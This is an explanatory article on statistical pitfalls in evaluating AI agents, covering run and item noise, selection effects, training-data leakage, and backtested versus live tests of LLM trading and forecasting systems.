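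Deciding when to stop can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer compares two equally good agents, checks the result after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this.

Reporting how often at least one of several attempts succeeds is legitimate if the result is clearly labeled that way. With one scaffold and five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times, while a single attempt solved 34.4% on average. The 52.9% figure is useful if the user can easily tell which attempt worked, and the 15.5% figure is useful if the agent has to be reliable.

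### Spending a limited budget

A tester with unlimited free items should run each one once, because a new item reduces both kinds of noise and a repeated item reduces only one. New items are seldom free, however. If finding and checking a problem costs *c*ₚ and one attempt costs *c*ᵣ, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise estimate for new items comes from about

*R* = √[(μ_w/σ_b²) × (*c*ₚ/*c*ᵣ)]

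runs per item. In their data, μ_w/σ_b² was about 0.28, so if a new problem costs 100 times as much as an attempt, the best number is about five. The exact number matters little, since a moderate error in either direction widens the interval by only a few percent.

The recommended starting point is two or three runs per item, which is enough for a rough estimate of μ_w and σ_b². A single run per item can't separate the two.

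If the claim is about the existing items, a tester can also save money by repeating only the uncertain ones. For example, if a model always gets the same result on 80 of 100 items and has an even chance on the other 20, running every item five times gives a standard error of 1 point. Running each stable item once and each uncertain item 21 times also takes 500 attempts, but lowers the standard error to 0.5 points. In practice, the tester has to find out which items are uncertain, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to do this during the test.

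Once every test item is in use, rewording the prompt can be better than repeating it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance in results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The best use of a budget was to add items until none were left, then add differently worded prompts. The tester has to average over the prompts, because picking the best one would again be a selection effect.

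More runs or more prompts can't correct for an unusual contest or month. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies from one contest to the next with a standard deviation of 4 points, because some organisers favour topics that suit it. A single contest leaves an error of 4 points, however many times the model takes it. Averaging four contests reduces the error to 2 points. Sometimes the only way to get the missing information is to wait for more contests, though the model may be out of date by the time the results are in.

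| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The claim is about these exact items, and scores differ between runs | Add runs, using σ and the smallest difference that matters |
| Two similar models took the same test, and a pilot shows more run noise than item noise | Add runs until the item noise is larger |
| The claim is about new items, and more unrelated items are available | Add items, with few runs of each |
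| Many items share a template, text or project | Add items from new groups |
| Every eligible item is in use, and unlimited runs would still leave the interval too wide | Wait for another window |
| All the items come from one contest or depend on the same events | Wait for another window, even if the interval looks narrow |
| The developer chose the configuration by its score on these items | Fix the configuration and wait for another window |
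| The difference is many times its standard error | Stop testing |

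## Does testing on events that have not happened yet solve the problem?

Testing on future events prevents leaked answers, because an outcome that has not happened yet cannot be in the training data. It only partly prevents selection effects. It also often makes results noisier, because outcomes arrive slowly, many depend on the same few events, and a developer may replace the model before enough have accumulated.

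### Fix everything, then wait

In an early example of a prospective test in finance, Leinweber and Sisk announced a strategy and promised to report its results six months later. According to Bailey and colleagues, they called this approach "model sequestration". Their audience did not have to trust them to ignore the test data, because it did not exist when they announced the strategy.

A prospective test of an AI system needs the same commitment. Before the first outcome, the tester fixes the model version, the prompt and tools, the scoring rule and the system's answers. A trading agent has to react to news, so the tester can't fix its decisions in advance, but can fix the agent and record each decision before its outcome. If the tester doesn't fix the scoring rule, they can later report either total return or the Sharpe ratio, whichever looks better. The tester should also announce the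 test at the start. Otherwise a company could begin 20 prospective tests and report only the best.

ForecastBench collects probabilities before the events happen. In mathematics, a developer can commit to one configuration before a contest and run it once on the day. The answers are available almost immediately, so the developer does not have to wait long.

Hidden test sets and registered analysis plans give some of the same protection without the wait for new events. A hidden test set can leak, and developers can overfit to it by submitting repeatedly. With a registered plan, researchers state their hypotheses and methods before they see the results. This limits selection but does not remove anything the model has memorized.

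In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) combined both methods in a system where a language model proposes trading rules. The system fixes its acceptance criteria in advance and can open the final test period only once. One proposed rule, for selling options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, had Sharpe ratios of 2.94 and 3.34 in the first two periods. In the final period, from February to August 2026, its ratio fell to 0.26, and the system rejected the rule.

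The final period lasted only six months, which is too short to confirm what looks like a clear case of overfitting. If the ratios are annual, the last one has a standard error of about 1.4, so the true ratio could be anywhere from −2.5 to 3.0. The test gave a good reason not to trade on the rule, but it didn't show that the rule was worthless.

### How thorough were the first tests of AI traders?

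Tests of language models that trade shares can suffer from leakage, selection effects and noise all at once. Most of the published evidence comes from backtests.

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in finance, including some that were not about trading. Only 26.8% mentioned that a model might use information from the future, and two (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias. These figures count mentions, so the share of papers that fixed either problem is probably lower.

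*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) looked more closely at 75 papers that tested trading. The median test covered 12 months, and half the papers deducted no trading costs. Fourteen tested on data from after the model's cutoff, and six tested live. Only seven corrected for multiple testing. Language models classified the papers, although a script checked that every quotation they relied on was real.

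Zhang registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the coding began. The first analysis script selected papers by the wrong criterion, which guaranteed a result of 100% for one hypothesis. Correcting the script to use the registered criterion gave 98%. Zhang reported that three of the five hypotheses failed.

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of selection in FinMem, a well-known system whose designers chose its risk setting by comparing returns in the test period. The designers also ran five repeated trials, but repeating a trial doesn't correct for having chosen the best setting.

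### What happened in longer and later tests?

FinMem's designers tested it on five shares, and FinAgent's designers tested their similar system on six assets, each for six months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a test called FINSABER to see whether the results would last.

They first repeated the original test period, October 2022 to April 2023, on four of the shares, and had trouble reproducing even the original results. FinMem's designers had reported a 62% return on Tesla. In the new runs, FinMem earned 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another, while holding Tesla lost 20%. On Microsoft, the reported return was 23%, but FinMem lost 7% with one version and gained 13% with the other.

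The researchers then extended the test to 2004–2024 and chose shares from historical lists of the S&P 500 index, including companies that later disappeared. When they picked shares at random, 91 different ones over the years, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Among recent winners, FinAgent earned a higher yearly return than buy-and-hold, 14.0% against 9.9%, but had a lower Sharpe ratio. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, the return beyond the reward for market risk.

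Most of those years were in the models' training data, so any leakage should have helped the agents. This makes their failure more convincing. There is less evidence on falling markets, because FINSABER counts a calendar year as a bear market if the index fell by at least 20%, and only 2008 qualifies in these two decades.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of five trading agents based on GPT-4o before and after the training cutoff. It tested them on Nasdaq 100 shares in the middle two quarters of 2021 and in the second half of 2024. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

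The researchers attribute the drop to memorised prices. They found that GPT-4o and two other models could answer between 85% and 93% of questions about past market movements, so the models had clearly memorised relevant information. But a drop between two half-years is weak evidence of how much that information helped. As Xu and colleagues point out, market conditions change along with the date, and two periods with the same overall return can still differ in other ways. All five agents also used the same model in the same market, so their results aren't independent.

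*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports a larger experiment with six models and 56 large American companies. The 91 runs covered 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026. Wang estimated each run's alpha, the return left after allowing for the market and three investment styles, such as buying recent winners. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the average was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

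Memory of how shares had moved made surprisingly little difference to GPT-5.6 Luna's performance. Without any market data, the model's guesses about share movements in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. Yet it had no significant alpha for that year, even in runs that showed the companies' real names.

### Live trading contests

A model in a live contest cannot have memorised the outcomes, because they have not happened yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models trade on current prices for 50 days. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a contest in which every agent starts with the same amount of money and trades at a fixed time each day. The contest had been running for two months when the paper was written. *PortBench* (2026) includes a live test of six models over 12 trading days in July 2026.

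These periods are far too short to measure trading skill. An annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2 over 50 trading days and about 4.6 over 12. If 20 agents with no skill traded independently for 50 days, the highest Sharpe ratio among them would average about 4. The figure would be lower for agents trading in the same market, because their returns are partly correlated.

LiveTradeBench also found that high scores on ordinary benchmarks did not translate into good trading. Trading may well require different skills, but returns over 50 days are mostly random, so they would correlate only weakly with benchmark scores even if the skills were the same.

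Longer live records are also discouraging. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two fleets of agents that traded for their users over six months. Neither fleet showed an ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall, and one lost money and did worse than a comparable group of retail traders. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that leading models also lost money in DeepFund, a live test of fund management. These results are good evidence that the agents had no large, reliable advantage, but they can't rule out a small one.

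A single run can also be misleading. Wang found that when the same model was run twice on the same period with different random seeds, its returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Organisers of a live contest could reduce this noise by running several copies of each agent side by side, but every copy would still face the same market.

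### One market phase can decide the ranking

Wang's results for runs with disguised company names and dates show how much the choice of period matters.

| Period | Average returns of the six models | Fund tracking the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, falling market | −8.4% to +1.4% | −18.6% |
| January to November 2026, rising market | −0.6% to +8.1% | +12.1% |

Every model would have beaten the market in a live contest held only in 2022 and lost to it in one held only in 2026. This is mainly because the agents kept about half their money out of shares, which helps when prices fall and hurts when they rise. Testing in a second period revealed this, which adding more trading days within 2022 would not have done.

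Forecasting contests have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues describe an early version of the ForecastBench question bank that contained 509 questions about whether a share price or similar quantity would be higher on a later date. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so one bad week for the market could settle many of these questions at once.

### A hundred forecasts, five events

Suppose two forecasters answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on every one. Forecaster A has a 60% chance of being right on each question. If the questions are independent, the standard error of A's score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and A has a 97% chance of getting more questions right than B.

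Now suppose that five elections decide all the answers, with 20 questions about each. For example, the questions might ask whether a tax will rise, a minister will resign or a treaty will survive, and each answer follows from who wins. A is then right on all 20 questions about an election or wrong on all 20. The standard error becomes √(0.6 × 0.4/5), or 21.9 points, and A beats B only if A is right about at least three elections. The chance of that is

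10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

The better forecaster therefore loses almost a third of the time, even with 100 questions. Adding 900 more questions about the same elections would not change that. The contest would need 100 elections, or 20 rounds with five new elections each, to be as informative as 100 independent questions.

The outcome of a real event rarely determines the answer to every question about it. If the correlation between questions about the same election is 0.3 instead of 1, the 100 questions give about as much information as 100/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 15, independent ones. The standard error is then 12.7 points, still more than twice the standard error for 100 independent questions.

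### How bold guesses win contests

Shared events also reward overconfidence. Suppose each of the five elections is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% for every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another 32 entrants each pick a different combination of winners and give every answer they favour an 80% chance. Five elections have 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations, so one of these entrants must get every answer right and score (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04.

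Five others are right about four elections and score 0.16, so the honest forecaster finishes seventh. In the next round, with five new toss-ups, the previous winner's expected score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.34, while the honest forecaster will again score 0.25. A worse forecaster won the first round, even though nobody cheated and no answer leaked.

Paleka and colleagues report that the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest had tried to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. They say it is unclear whether language models do anything similar. A developer could still benefit from this strategy unintentionally, by entering several overconfident models and promoting the one that happened to be right. ForecastBench has more than 500 forecasters, so the top-ranked one could easily be there by luck.

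Judging forecasters over several rounds with different major events makes it less likely that a bold guesser will come out ahead by luck. A good forecaster's advantage accumulates over the rounds, and the guesser would have to be lucky in every one to match it.

### Can a model last long enough?

Collecting enough events takes time. A typical run in Wang's study covered about a year, and its alpha had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. If an agent's true alpha were 5% a year, which would be an excellent result, a test would need to run for about 16 years, or (2.8 × 7.2/5)², to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

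No current model will be in use for that long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. An investment firm could keep its trading software and replace the model whenever a better one comes out, but the record would then cover several different agents. A new model also can't trade in a contest that has already ended, so two models are directly comparable only if both traded during the same period.

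Forecasting questions are less demanding because a contest can ask about hundreds of subjects at once. But testers have to wait for the outcomes, so they still tend to favour questions that resolve within weeks. A model that forecasts next month's inflation well may be poor at forecasting an election three years away, and its developer will probably have retired it before the election result is known.

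One possible shortcut is to judge a model's written reasons before the outcomes arrive. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested this with 1,000 simulated investment decisions and three language models as judges. The judges agreed fairly well on the overall scores, but correct explanations of at most 60 tokens scored 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones on a five-point scale. The judges seem to have rewarded length and style, and their agreement made the scores look more trustworthy than they were. The researchers had registered this check in advance, and they don't present the scores as a measure of investment skill.

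### Is live testing the only sound kind?

The case for relying only on live tests is that every other kind needs an assumption about what the model knew. Training cutoffs can be wrong, a search tool can return later information, and nobody can inspect everything a model remembers. A live test avoids these problems because the outcome is not yet known when the model makes its prediction. Paleka and colleagues describe waiting for questions to resolve as the gold standard.

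But a live test can also be misleading about where a good score came from. A forecaster with web access can match the crowd by copying the current odds on a prediction market. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the market odds and measuring how much it improves on them. A live record that leaves out trading costs also doesn't show that a strategy would make money. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly warns that strictly controlling dates does not make a test realistic.

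The main argument for dated tests is that a small, known bias can do less harm than a large random error. In the election example with a correlation of 0.3, a live round had a standard error of 12.7 points. A dated test with 1,000 independent questions would have a standard error of 1.5 points. If leakage raised its score by 5 points, its typical error would be √(5² + 1.5²), or 5.2 points, less than half the live round's.

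This argument works only if the tester has reason to think that leakage adds 5 points and not 20. An external reference, such as the clean models Zhang and Stadie used, can sometimes provide that reason.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) applied the same idea to language models that interpret central bank statements. It compared modern models with models that could not have seen the outcomes, and concluded that the modern ones remembered them. Within any one year, however, there were too few varied outcomes to tell whether a model remembered particular quarters, and comparing it with other models doesn't add independent events to the test.

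Only live testing therefore excludes leaked outcomes without further assumptions, but dated tests can also be sound. They can cover many market phases, and researchers can repeat them with new models. FINSABER shows that they are especially useful for negative results, because a model that fails even when leakage could have helped it would probably not have done better on a clean test.

| Test | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
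|---|---|---|
| Live test with every entry reported | This model and setup did better than its rivals on the events of this period | Few independent events |
| Post-cutoff test with the configuration fixed in advance and no access to newer information | The model can handle new items of this kind | Short window for recent models |
| Dated test with an external reference | The model does well over many years or market phases | The reference may not be comparable |
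| Dated test without a reference | The model has no large advantage, if it does badly | A good score may come from memory |

A developer with many candidate agents can eliminate most of them with little effort by testing them on past events from after the training cutoff. If the developer then announces a test of one surviving agent on events that have not happened yet, the result needs no correction for the discarded candidates.
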